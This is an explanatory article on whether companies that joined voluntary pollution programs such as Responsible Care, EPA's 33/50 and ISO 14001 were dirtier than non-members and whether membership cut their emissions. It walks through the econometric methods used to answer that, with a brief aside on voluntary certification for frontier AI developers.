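# Who joined voluntary environmental and chemical industry programs, and whether they improved

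## What are voluntary environmental programs, and why does it matter who joins?

A voluntary environmental program sets out duties that go beyond the law for companies that choose to join. Governments, trade associations and standards bodies run these programs, which spread from the late 1980s to supplement regulation and, in some industries, to prevent new regulation. Members can usually show customers, neighbors and officials the program's name, a certificate or a logo.

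A voluntary program's members can be dirtier than the companies outside it, so membership alone doesn't show that a company is cleaner. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox give two reasons why this might happen, before testing the idea on the chemical industry. A heavy polluter is a more likely target for campaigners, lawsuits and inspectors, so it gains more from whatever protection membership provides. It also has more to learn from other members, because it has not yet made the basic improvements.

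Who joins matters to anyone who bases decisions on membership. King and Lenox note that some socially responsible fund managers were already rewarding companies that adopted trade association standards. If the members are the worse polluters, that money goes to the wrong companies. But heavy polluters also have the most pollution to cut, so a program that attracted them and got them to cut it would do more good than one that certified companies with little left to fix. Their membership is a problem if they keep polluting as much as before.

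Policy researchers now ask the same question about frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because some proposals would let them choose whether to seek certification from a private body. Such a scheme would miss the developers that most need checking if only careful ones opted in, and it could give any careless ones that joined a reputation they had not earned.

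### The three main programs

Responsible Care is the program of the main US chemical trade association, then the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council. The association took the idea from its Canadian counterpart and passed a bylaw requiring members to take part. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1990-1991 Directory* (1990) dates the bylaw to October 1988, while King and Lenox put the start a year later. Members signed ten guiding principles and worked toward six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices on matters from process safety to emergency planning with neighbors. Through the 1990s members mostly graded themselves. Each company submitted a yearly self-assessment signed by its chief executive, and the association introduced optional review by an outside team in 1994. In 2002 the board adopted changes that made certification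 by an outside auditor compulsory, according to a 2006 *Quality Digest* article by Phillips, then the program's managing director. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification* (2019) also requires members to carry out codes on security, product safety and process safety, and to report performance figures every year.

Members that fell short faced little risk of punishment. The association's stated policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently violated the code, but it had expelled no one when King and Lenox wrote. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), some firms reportedly resigned under pressure to improve. The Canadian association did ask one company to leave for neglecting the public outreach requirements.

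Responsible Care is voluntary only in the sense that a chemical company can choose whether to belong to the association that requires it. The company must accept or refuse the program together with the rest of membership, including the association's lobbying. The American textile manufacturers' association instead made its environmental code optional for members, and Nash reports that about a third of them adopted it.

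In early 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 program by writing to the chief executives of companies that released any of 17 high-priority toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, and asking them to pledge cuts. The program was named for its national targets, which were to reduce releases to 33% below the 1988 level by 1992 and 50% below it by 1995. Companies set their own goals, and some of the 1,294 that signed up made general commitments without numerical targets, according to EPA's final account of the program (EPA 1999).

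These pledges had no legal force, and companies were "free to renege," according to Arora and Cason in Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* (1994). EPA's *Enforcement Role in the 33/50 Program (Industrial Toxics Project)* (1991) barred inspectors from visiting a plant to review its pledge or progress, although the agency would check the claims of companies that applied for an award. The policy also barred the agency from singling out companies that declined to join, and it did not protect members from enforcement of existing law. Members got public recognition, some technical help and a chance at an award. The agency's final tally lists 186 companies that missed their pledges, and the program had no penalty for them.

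ISO 14001 is a management standard open to any organization in any industry. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published it in 1996, and the current edition came out on April 15, 2026, according to the certification company DNV's *ISO 14001 revision*. To conform, a company must run an environmental management system with a written policy, objectives, emergency procedures, regular checks on its legal compliance, internal audits and reviews by management. It may declare that it conforms or hire an outside certifier. CSQA's *The new ISO 14001:2026 has been published* reports that more than 670,000 organizations held certificates in ISO's 2024 survey.

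Of the three, ISO 14001 has the most clearly defined procedure for handling failures. If the auditor finds a minor lapse, the company has a set period to fix it and send proof. According to *ISO 14001*, from another certifier, NSF, a major lapse will probably require another audit before the company can be certified, and the certification cycle lasts three years.

| | Responsible Care | 33/50 | ISO 14001 |
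|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Chemical trade association | US EPA, 1991–1995 | ISO writes the standard; separate bodies certify |
| What a member must do | Follow codes of management practice | Pledge to cut releases of 17 chemicals | Run an environmental management system |
| Who checks | The company itself at first; outside auditors under the 2002 rules | Nobody checks the pledge as such | An outside auditor, if the company wants a certificate |
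| What follows failure | Peer pressure; expulsion possible on paper | Nothing | Time to correct, a repeat audit, or no certificate |

### Rules about practices and rules about results

Responsible Care and ISO 14001 consist almost entirely of rules about practices, such as having a plan, training staff, auditing the plant, and looking for improvements. A rule about results would instead set a level, such as a maximum number of pounds of benzene a year.

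Responsible Care's original pollution prevention code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or redesigning a production process, but also by using less paper in its offices. The 2019 specification requires goals to come with deadlines, responsibilities and resources, but the company still picks the goals.

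ISO 14001 works the same way. A joint statement by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum, whose members accredit certifiers, explains that a certificate gives confidence in an organization's ability to meet its own environmental policy, and that the standard contains no specific performance criteria. The final draft of the 2026 edition, ISO's *Environmental management systems*, keeps that wording. Two factories that make the same product could therefore both be correctly certified even if one emitted ten times as much as the other, provided that both had the required system in place.

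An audit can only confirm what the rules ask for. Nash cites Responsible Care's optional reviews in the 1990s, in which the team would check that a company had a documented plan for chemical transport accidents but not whether the plan worked. Some manufacturers wanted more from the chemical distributors' own program, so they negotiated an extra inspection that would describe how workers actually unloaded hazardous chemicals from trucks, not just confirm that a written procedure existed.

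One argument for practice rules is that a single emissions limit would hardly suit plants that differ so much. Makers of industrial gases emit little, while makers of some synthetic fibers emit large amounts of dangerous substances. Another is that a company with a working system may find savings that no outsider would have known to demand. The drawback is that a poor performer can join without first improving.

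The 33/50 program focused on results, but its 33% and 50% targets applied to the country as a whole. No company had to cut by any amount it had not chosen.

How far a program goes beyond the law can also change even if the program's text stays the same. Phillips reports that, by the association's own estimate, 87% of Responsible Care went beyond US regulation in 1988 but only 25% did by 2002, because regulation had come to require much of what was once voluntary.

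### Self-selection, adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding

Self-selection means that members differ from non-members because companies choose whether to join. People who sign up for a running club are probably fitter than their neighbors before the first session, so the club shouldn't get credit for that difference. Researchers who estimate what a program changed likewise have to separate its effect from differences that existed before companies joined.

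Adverse selection means that poorer performers are more likely to join. Health insurance is the textbook example, because when everyone is charged the same price, insurance is worth most to people who expect to get sick. Similarly, a program's logo may be worth more to a company with a history of spills than to one with a clean record.

Moral hazard occurs after joining, when a member makes less effort because membership protects it from pressure, as a driver with theft insurance may stop locking the car. King and Lenox describe how membership could provide this protection. After an accident, a member can point to the program as evidence that it followed accepted practice, and the more alike all members look from outside, the harder it is for critics to pick out the bad ones. Adverse selection and moral hazard can both result in a program full of dirty companies, but the remedies differ.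 Stricter admission would help with adverse selection but do little about moral hazard.

Free riding means benefiting from others' effort without contributing. Chemical companies can free ride on their industry's reputation. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) describes how Dow Canada measured public opinion around its plants in the early 1980s. People within six kilometers judged Dow on its own conduct, while those farther away judged it by the industry. A company judged by its industry benefits when its competitors behave well, regardless of its own conduct and whether or not it joins the program.

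A program can survive free riding. King and Lenox, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, argue that a company as large as DuPont has such a stake in the industry's reputation that it may find the effort worthwhile even if others do little. The theory therefore predicts that two kinds of companies will volunteer, large and visible ones protecting their reputations and heavy polluters trying to shield themselves from scrutiny, though one company can be both.

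Whether the two can keep sharing a logo is a version of the problem the economist George Akerlof called the "market for lemons" in 1970. Suppose half the used cars for sale are good and worth $10,000, half are bad and worth $4,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will pay no more than the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, buyers realize that only bad cars are left, and the price drops to $4,000.

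A program's reputation could decline in the same way. If outsiders cannot tell a careful member from a careless one, they judge both by the average. Careful companies then benefit less from their efforts, so some leave or never join, which lowers the average further. King and Lenox conclude that preventing this requires outsiders who can see how members perform.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

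Outsiders can find data on toxic pollution in the United States in the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public database of releases from individual plants. Most of the American studies use it. The inventory grew out of a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. In 1986 Congress passed a law on the public's right to know about chemical hazards, and the data begin with 1987.

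Each year a plant reports how many pounds of each chemical it released into the air, into water, onto land or underground, and how many it sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal. In the years that King and Lenox studied, 1987 to 1996, manufacturing plants had to report if they had at least ten full-time employees and either made or processed 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year or used more than 10,000 pounds. The list then had more than 320 chemicals. EPA still changes it, and added 12 chemicals in 2022 in response to one petition.

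Public reporting of pollution put pressure on companies before 33/50 existed. Arora and Cason write that Monsanto learned from the first reports that it was among the largest polluters, and pledged to cut its toxic air releases by 90% by the end of 1992. Citizen groups took out a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* naming the top ten polluters of land, water and air, and companies that featured prominently in it went straight to EPA with promises.

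Plants report their own figures, and their owners may want to look cleaner than they are. EPA pursues plants that fail to file, but it audits the quality of only some reports. Plants may also correct a report for any past year, so the total for 1988 depends slightly on when someone looks it up. A plant that falls below the reporting thresholds drops out of the data. Because the TRI does not record how much a plant produces, researchers need other sources to tell a dirty plant from one that is just large.

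Pounds are also a crude measure because the database covers chemicals as different as food coloring and phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War. Many studies therefore use toxicity-weighted emissions, which count each chemical in proportion to how harmful it is. King and Lenox divide the pounds released of each chemical by the size of accidental spill that must be reported to the government. The reporting threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. A plant that stops using a mild solvent can cut its total emissions by many tons but barely improve its toxicity-weighted score.

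## How can a study separate who joined from what joining changed?

Suppose the TRI shows that a program's members cut their emissions by 40%. That figure alone doesn't measure the program's effect, because the members might have cut just as much without it. A new law may have forced the cuts, or a recession may have idled half their production lines. The program effect is the difference between what members did and what they would have done had they not joined. Nobody can observe what they would have done, called the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it, usually from companies that didn't join.

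The drop in emissions at plants that join a program can overstate the program's effect. In 2007 Ohio's environmental agency invited 100 of the state's largest emitters to join the Tox-Minus Initiative and set their own five-year goals for cutting toxic releases. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016) followed 48 of the 53 plants that joined. Average air emissions at those plants fell 69%, from about 1,006,000 pounds in 2003 to 312,000 in 2012. But the average at 264 Ohio plants that did not join fell 63% over the same years.

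Self-selection can bias a simple comparison of members and non-members in either direction. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain why in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a study of Responsible Care. The program looks worse than it is if companies join because they find pollution hard to cut and want advice, and better than it is if the companies that join were going to cut pollution anyway.

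### Pounds or percentages

Even with a comparison group, the verdict can depend on the scale. Here are emissions, in pounds, for an invented program.

| | Before | After | Cut in pounds | Cut in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Non-members | 50 | 28 | 22 | 44% |

Members cut 18 pounds more than non-members but a smaller percentage (40% versus 44%), so the program looks successful only when cuts are measured in pounds. If members had cut at the non-members' rate, they would have ended at 56 pounds (100 × 28/50). They ended at 60, about 7% higher.

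The two conclusions depend on different assumptions about what members would have done if they had not joined. Comparing pounds means assuming that they would have cut 22 pounds, as non-members did, while comparing percentages means assuming that they would have matched the non-members' 44% cut. The percentage assumption is usually easier to believe when one group starts out much larger, because a plant with twice the emissions probably has about twice as much to cut. But comparing percentages counts a plant that goes from two pounds to one the same as a plant that goes from two million to one million, although the big plant's neighbors gain far more.

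Researchers who want to compare percentage changes usually analyze the logarithm of emissions, because equal percentage changes are equal distances on a logarithmic scale. In the Ohio analysis that Griffiths and colleagues consider most defensible, both joining and being invited were associated with significantly larger cuts when emissions were measured in pounds, but neither was when the analysis used logarithms.

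### Probit models of who joins

A probit model estimates how a company's characteristics relate to its chance of joining. The researcher gives each company a score, a weighted sum of characteristics such as size and past emissions, and converts the score to a probability:

P(join) = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here the x's are the characteristics, the b's are the weights, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the score. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of joining, 1 means 84%, and −1 means 16%. The researcher chooses the weights that best fit the data on who joined. A logit model works the same way but uses a slightly different curve.

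A positive weight on past emissions is evidence of adverse selection because it means dirtier companies were more likely to join than otherwise similar cleaner ones. In Ohio, heavier emissions raised the predicted chance of joining among plants the agency had not invited, but made almost no difference among invited plants, nearly all of which were already heavy emitters.

The weights can be misleading if the model omits a factor that affects joining. Large companies tend to emit more and also have more reputation to protect, so if the model leaves out company size, part of the effect of size will appear as an effect of pollution. A probit model also describes only who joins, so estimating what happened afterward takes other methods.

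### Difference-in-differences

The simplest of those methods compares changes instead of levels. In the invented program, the calculation in pounds is:

(60 − 100) − (28 − 50) = −40 + 22 = −18

Subtracting the non-members' change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a recession or a cheaper substitute for a solvent. Without this step, a program can appear to have an effect when it had none. Innes and Sam (2008) describe a dispute over 33/50 in which later researchers argued that an apparent program effect disappeared once they accounted for time effects.

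The method works only if members would have followed the same trend as non-members without the program. Researchers can check whether the two groups had similar trends before the program began, but this doesn't guarantee that the trends would have stayed similar.

Other regulation can distort a comparison of members and non-members. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) reports that chemicals covered by the Clean Air Act make up about half of all TRI releases by weight. If members emit more of those chemicals than non-members do, they will cut more because of the law, and the comparison will wrongly attribute those cuts to the program. A researcher could try to analyze the regulated chemicals separately, but Bui and Kapon found serious errors in how the TRI labels them. The act covers all 17 of the 33/50 chemicals, but the database marked only two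 as covered.

Plants that stop reporting can also distort the comparison. In Ohio, 78 of 358 non-participants had no air emissions report for 2012, compared with three participants. About 60% of the 78 had gone out of business, for reasons unrelated to emissions. Griffiths and colleagues left out the plants without a 2012 report. Counting closed plants as having zero emissions would have made non-participants seem to have cut their emissions dramatically.

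### Fixed effects

With several years of data, a researcher can compare each plant with itself. The model gives every plant its own constant, the "fixed effect," which absorbs whatever about the plant does not change, including its location and basic design:

emissions of plant i in year t = aᵢ + year effect + d × member + error

The constant aᵢ is plant i's usual level, "member" is 1 in years when the plant belongs to the program and 0 otherwise, and d is the estimated program effect. Because aᵢ accounts for each plant's usual level, a plant that always pollutes heavily no longer makes the program look less effective just by belonging to it.

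The estimate of d comes only from plants that change status. Plants that belong in every year of the data, or in none, have no before and after to compare, so they only help to estimate the general trend. This is a small problem for a program like Tox-Minus, where every member joined partway through the data, but a larger one for Responsible Care, because most of its members already belonged to the trade association when the program began. The number of member companies in Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data only grew from 126 in 1988 to 142 in 2001. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticize King and Lenox's fixed-effects estimate for relying on the few plants that switched. With so few, a result of "no significant effect" may just mean that the estimate is too imprecise to detect one.

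Plants that switch membership status may also be unusual. Some switch because a member company buys them, and a new owner may change much else about how a plant runs. A fixed effect cannot remove the influence of anything that changes at the same time as membership.

### Matching

Matching pairs each member with a non-member that looked similar before the program. Since two plants are rarely alike in every characteristic, researchers often match on the propensity score, the probability of joining estimated with a probit or logit model. They may also set a maximum gap between scores, called a caliper, and discard members that have no non-member within it.

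In Ohio, matching produced a much fairer comparison group. In 2003, the average participant emitted almost four times as much as the average non-participant. The 48 matched non-participants emitted an average of about 801,000 pounds that year, within roughly 20% of the participants' average.

Matching removes only differences that the researcher can measure. If two plants have the same size, industry and emissions but only one has a manager who cares about pollution, that manager may be why the plant both joined and improved. Matching also fails when no similar non-members exist. When Griffiths and colleagues added past enforcement actions to their model, the scores of members and non-members no longer overlapped.

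Matching can also change the results substantially. The Ohio study estimated the cut associated with an invitation among plants that did not join. When it compared 2003 with 2012, matching lowered the estimate from about 831,000 pounds to 231,000. When it used every year and fixed effects, matching raised the estimate from about 346,000 pounds to 708,000. No single one of these estimates deserves much weight.

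### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable is something that affects whether a company joins but has no other connection with its emissions. Suppose 60% of plants with a certain trait belong to a program, compared with 20% of plants without it, and plants with the trait emit 4% less on average. If the trait affects emissions only through membership, the 40-point difference in membership produced the 4% difference in emissions, so membership cuts emissions by about 10%. Unlike matching, this method can work even when researchers cannot observe the reasons for joining.

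Such a trait is hard to find. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger use the fact that a company joins Responsible Care with all its plants. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for Dow. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey should not directly change emissions in Louisiana. That reasoning fails if engineers who solve a problem at one plant pass the solution to the other.

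Companies with a single plant have no other plants to use, so the instruments for the full sample include whether a company belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. Earlier membership predicts later membership well, but it is harder to believe that earlier membership is linked to emissions only through later membership, since companies that joined a trade association early may have lasting differences in how they handle waste.

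When researchers have more instruments than they need, they can test whether the instruments produce compatible estimates. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's instruments passed this test, but instruments that share a flaw could pass too, and the researchers acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument valid. In their study, a simple regression put members' toxicity-weighted air emissions per employee about a quarter above those of comparable non-members, while the instrumental-variable estimate was about 5% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

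An instrument that barely affects joining is no use either, because small errors then produce large swings in the estimate. Griffiths and colleagues decided against using an instrument for Ohio, where the program covered many industries and a valid instrument would have required very detailed data on each plant.

### Joining after a bad year

Emissions vary from year to year, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more normal one, which statisticians call regression to the mean. A plant that usually emits 80 pounds might emit 100 in a year with a leak, join a program because of the bad publicity, and then return to 80. It would seem to have cut emissions by 20% even though its operation hadn't improved. When companies join after bad years, regression to the mean makes a program look more effective than it is.

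Ohio chose which plants to invite by their releases in a single year, 2005, so some of them probably had unusually high releases that year. Griffiths and colleagues interpret the larger cuts at invited plants as a response to the regulator's attention, but some of the drop could be a return to normal levels. In the matched comparison that started from 2003, before the selection year, the effect of an invitation was not statistically significant.

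Matching can cause the opposite error. If a researcher pairs members whose emissions are consistently high with non-members whose emissions were high only in the matching year, the non-members' emissions will fall without the program, and the program will look less effective than it is. Matching on average emissions over several past years, as the Ohio study did, reduces this risk.

### Errors in self-reported emissions

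Plants often estimate their emissions instead of measuring them. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared TRI reports with readings from EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the drops in measured concentrations. They also checked the reports against Benford's law, a pattern found in many collections of real-world quantities, in which about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests that plants reported inaccurate estimates for those two heavily regulated chemicals.

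More recent measurements show much larger errors at some plants. EPA made 20 coke works, chemical plants and steel mills temporarily put air monitors around their perimeters. ProPublica's *The EPA Let Companies Estimate Their Own Pollution Levels* compares the readings with the concentrations EPA's model predicted from the plants' own figures, and the readings were higher in 36 of 37 comparisons. Near Pittsburgh, benzene at the edge of one coke works was 37 times the predicted level. The plants had relied on emission factors, standard figures for how much a given process leaks. A former EPA inspector told ProPublica that the companies were probably not underestimating on purpose, because leaks from so many valves and pipes are nearly impossible to estimate without measuring. Simpler plants probably make smaller errors.

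Reported emissions can also be too high. In another investigation, ProPublica reporters pursued inventory figures that suggested potentially severe health effects, then learned that the figures were false. EPA catches some errors. Its *TRI Connections* reports that the agency flagged almost 2,000 possible problems in the 2023 data, and that plants responded with about 1,000 revisions or late reports.

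The effect of errors in reported emissions depends on the kind of error. If a plant reports a tenth of its true emissions every year, its percentage change is still correct, so the error doesn't affect a comparison in logarithms. Random errors mostly make an estimate less precise. The most serious errors are those that change when a plant joins. A member eager to show progress might switch to an estimation method that gives lower emissions, which would make the program look better, while a member that starts measuring properly might find leaks it had never counted, which would make the program look worse. Researchers can't know in advance which effect will be larger.

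Adjusting for production adds more error. King and Lenox used the ratio of this year's output to last year's that plants report. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn that a plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80, and they argue that such noise pushed King and Lenox's estimate toward zero. They use the number of employees instead, but this makes a plant that automates seem to pollute more per unit of output even if it doesn't.

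### One membership for many plants

Some datasets record which companies joined but not which of their plants took part. If a company has ten plants, and the four that take part each cut an extra 10%, a study that counts all ten as members will find an average extra cut of only 4%. This error normally pulls the estimate toward zero. In *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, for example, Bi and Khanna (2012) estimated a smaller effect when they measured participation by company instead of by plant.

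Records for individual plants can mislead in the other direction. If a company moved its dirtiest production from a participating plant to one outside the program, a study of plants would record an improvement even though the company's total had not changed. In Responsible Care, a company's decision to join covers all of its chemical plants, so it is correct to count them all as members. But a researcher who treats 20 plants that share one decision as 20 independent tests of the program will overstate the precision of the result.

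### Improvements that spread to non-members

A program can also change what non-members do. If members publicize a cheaper way to recover solvent, their competitors may copy it. Non-members' performance is then a poor estimate of what would have happened without the program, and comparing members with non-members understates how much the program achieved.

In the invented example, suppose non-members fell from 50 pounds to 28 partly because they copied members, and would have fallen only to 32 without the program. That would have been a 36% drop. The same percentage drop would have taken members from 100 pounds to 64. They ended at 60, about 6% lower, so even the percentage comparison now favors the program.

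Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020), in *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects*, therefore separate the effect of participating from the effect of the program as a whole. Using data from 33/50, they show that researchers who ignore spillovers can significantly underestimate the program's impact. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger concede that spillovers could bias their own results in the same way, but they expect members to learn more from one another than outsiders learn from members.

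Bui and Kapon measured spillovers directly. They used 16 years of data on nearly 6,500 manufacturing plants to study state programs that offered help with preventing pollution. States adopted the programs at different times, so Bui and Kapon could compare plants by whether their state had a program rather than by whether the plants chose to take part. They estimate that the programs cut the average plant's annual releases by 11% to 15%. A plant's releases fell more when a larger share of its industry's plants in other states had access to such help, and the information seems to have spread mainly within industries, not between neighboring states.

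## Who belonged to Responsible Care, and did members improve before outside audits?

Members of Responsible Care polluted more than other chemical companies of similar size in the same industries. The two main studies of their toxic emissions cover the years when members assessed themselves, from 1989 to about 2001, and neither found that membership reduced those emissions. Membership may have prevented serious accidents, but the evidence for this is a single study with some weak points.

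### How the program began

The Canadian chemical producers' association published its first statement of Responsible Care in February 1984, ten months before the gas leak at Bhopal. Signing was optional at first. According to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *History of Responsible Care® Canada*, 96% of members had signed by the time the board voted unanimously to make the program compulsory.

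The American association took up the idea after Bhopal damaged the whole industry's reputation. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, write that it was also motivated by a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, and by the prospect of stricter regulation. King and Lenox cite industry polls in which favorable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, while unfavorable opinion rose from 40% to 58%.

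The board approved Responsible Care unanimously in September 1988, according to minutes from the Chemical Manufacturers Association (1988). The association's committee on public perception had proposed the program, and the board gave it three staff and $250,000 for the rest of the fiscal year. Companies had just filed their first reports to the Toxics Release Inventory, so the board also discussed a program to cut the releases they had reported. One option was a target per unit of production, like the one in the association's energy program of the 1970s. The chairman, Robert Forney, summed up the discussion by advising against industry-wide numerical goals and in favor of local or company goals. He suggested that a Responsible Care code might be the best place for them. The pollution code that the association later wrote had no numerical targets.

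Members initially faced little pressure even from one another. Nash reports that until 1996 they had no deadline for implementing the codes, and only the consultant who added up the self-assessments knew how each company was doing. In 1996 the board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and arranged for one of its committees to receive the names of lagging companies, so that board members and staff could urge them to do more. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on some aspects of the codes and share the ranking with them. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they cover the program's most lenient period.

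### Measuring how dirty a company is for its size

King and Lenox combined the inventory's figures for 1987 to 1996 with employee counts from Dun & Bradstreet, a business information company. The combined data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

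To allow for differences in size and product, King and Lenox estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit, separately for each narrowly defined industry and each year:

expected emissions = a + b₁ × size + b₂ × size²

Emissions are weighted by toxicity, and size is the number of employees. The squared term lets emissions rise faster or slower than size. A plant's "relative emissions" are its actual emissions minus the emissions the formula predicts, measured in standard deviations. Suppose the formula predicts 100 weighted pounds for a plant with 200 workers in some industry, and the standard deviation of the differences is 40. Such a plant scores 1.5 if it emits 160 pounds and −0.5 if it emits 80. A company's score is the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

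This score doesn't penalize a company for making something inherently dirty, so King and Lenox added a second measure, "sector emissions," based on the emissions per employee of the industries a company operates in. With both measures, they could tell whether members came from dirty industries, were dirtier than their direct competitors, or both.

They also needed to know which companies had a public reputation to protect. They asked business students at New York University, in groups of 25 to 35, whether they recognized each company's name or any of its brands. On average, fewer than 4% of the students recognized a given company.

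### Members were larger, better known and dirtier

In King and Lenox's probit model for 1990, companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they were large, well known, focused on chemicals, in a dirtier industry, or dirty by the standards of their own industry. All five effects were statistically significant, but they differed in size. The table shows the chances of membership, calculated from the model's weights, for a company that is average in every respect and for companies that differ from it by one standard deviation in one respect.

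| Company | Chance of belonging in 1990 |
|---|---|
| Average in every respect | 3% |
| Dirtier than its direct competitors | 5% |
| Better known | 5% |
| Larger | 9% |
| In dirtier industries | 9% |

Responsible Care members were typically large companies in polluting industries. On average, they also polluted somewhat more than others in their industry, but this mattered less for membership than size or industry did.

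Members may have looked dirtier than they were. King and Lenox suggest that members might have reported their emissions more fully than other companies did. Members might also have produced more per worker, in which case a formula based on the number of workers would underestimate the size of their plants and the pollution to be expected from them.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found a similar pattern in data through 2001. The average member plant had 264 employees, compared with 102 at other plants, and its toxicity-weighted air emissions per employee were about three times as high. These figures are not adjusted for industry, and they have the same weakness of using the number of employees as a proxy for output.

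### Most members were there before the code

The trade association that made Responsible Care a condition of membership dates back to a group of sulfuric acid producers in 1872. It was founded to protect its members from harmful regulation and was still doing so in 1988. At the meeting that approved Responsible Care, the chairman named blocking a clean air bill as one of the association's two major achievements since June.

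In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data, 89% of the yearly records for member plants came from companies that already belonged to the chemical lobby in 1988 and 1989. King and Lenox's result for 1990 therefore largely reflects who belonged to that lobby. Heavy polluters have more to lose from new regulation, so they would have had a reason to belong even without Responsible Care.

King and Lenox tested whether the program itself had caused adverse selection, with dirty companies joining for the protection it offered and clean ones leaving to avoid being associated with them. They compared companies that joined or left between 1991 and 1996 with companies that stayed outside. The joiners were dirtier than the outsiders, but by a smaller estimated margin than the members of 1990. The leavers were also dirtier than the outsiders, the opposite of what would be expected if clean companies were leaving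 in large numbers. King and Lenox concluded that dirty companies were not rushing to join and that the membership's character was fairly stable.

Companies rarely joined or left the program. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimate that an otherwise average plant had less than a 2% chance of being in it if the plant's owner had not belonged the year before, and a 91% chance if the owner had. A company that disliked the code could escape it only by giving up the association's lobbying, and leaving might also have looked bad to customers and regulators. Membership is therefore weak evidence of which chemical companies would have accepted the code if the association had offered it separately.

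### Did members improve faster than other companies?

King and Lenox measured improvement as the yearly fall in a company's relative emissions. They first compared members with non-members from 1990 to 1996, allowing for differences in size, industry, public recognition and current emissions. Members improved more slowly, by 0.045 standard deviations a year. The difference was 0.021 when King and Lenox compared plants instead of companies. Both differences were statistically significant.

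Adding fixed effects raised the estimated disadvantage for member companies to 0.070 but nearly tripled its margin of error, because so few companies joined or left. For plants, the estimated disadvantage shrank to 0.009. Neither result was statistically significant.

The 95% range for companies runs from members improving 0.15 standard deviations a year more slowly to 0.01 faster, and the range for plants runs from 0.05 slower to 0.03 faster. Both ranges exclude a large benefit but include a moderate harm. King and Lenox likewise urge caution about saying that the program slowed members' improvement, and they are more confident that it did not speed it up.

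Another of King and Lenox's tests depends less on companies that switched. Because the inventory began before the program did, they could compare how the rates of improvement of the association's members and other companies changed after 1990. This difference-in-differences comparison uses each company's total toxicity-weighted emissions. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. Among plants, the increases were about 13 points for non-members and 6 for members. The difference between the groups was significant for both companies and plants, and remained so with fixed effects.

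That is probably King and Lenox's best evidence that members fell behind, but the "before" period covers only 1987 to 1989, the first three years of public reporting, when many plants were still learning to estimate their releases. The board had also approved the program in 1988, so members may have begun to respond before that period ended. EPA's 33/50 program started in early 1991, so Responsible Care was not the only new influence on chemical companies.

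King and Lenox suggest, more favorably to the program, that Responsible Care may have turned the attention of campaigners and regulators toward companies outside it, which then reduced their pollution. If so, the program did some good, but comparing members with non-members makes that good look like a failure. Their data can't show whether this happened.

Members did improve, though more slowly than nonmembers. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. If members had overstated their emissions in 1990, or had already made the easy cuts, they would have had less room to improve than their scores suggested. Emissions tend to fall in steps, when a plant installs a scrubber or a new process, so one year's change is a poor measure of effort. King and Lenox's main company model explains only about 7% of the variation in improvement.

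### One study, two estimates

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the instrumental variables described earlier to account for differences between members and non-members that King and Lenox could not measure. In their working paper, they estimated that membership raised emissions per employee by about 5%, with a 95% range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase.

The version they published in 2013 reports a much worse result. It estimates that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. Emissions across the sample were falling by 4% a year, so membership set a plant back by about four years of ordinary progress.

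| | Working paper | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 2,735 | 3,278 |
| Companies | 1,523 | 1,759 |
| Years | 1988–2001 | 1988–2001 |
| Effect of membership on emissions intensity | +5%, not significant | +15.1% |
| Yearly fall in emissions at all plants | 6% | 4% |

The published estimate is above the working paper's 95% range, even though the program, the years and the researchers are the same. That range accounts for chance but not for researchers' decisions about which plants to include and how to model them, and here those decisions mattered more than chance.

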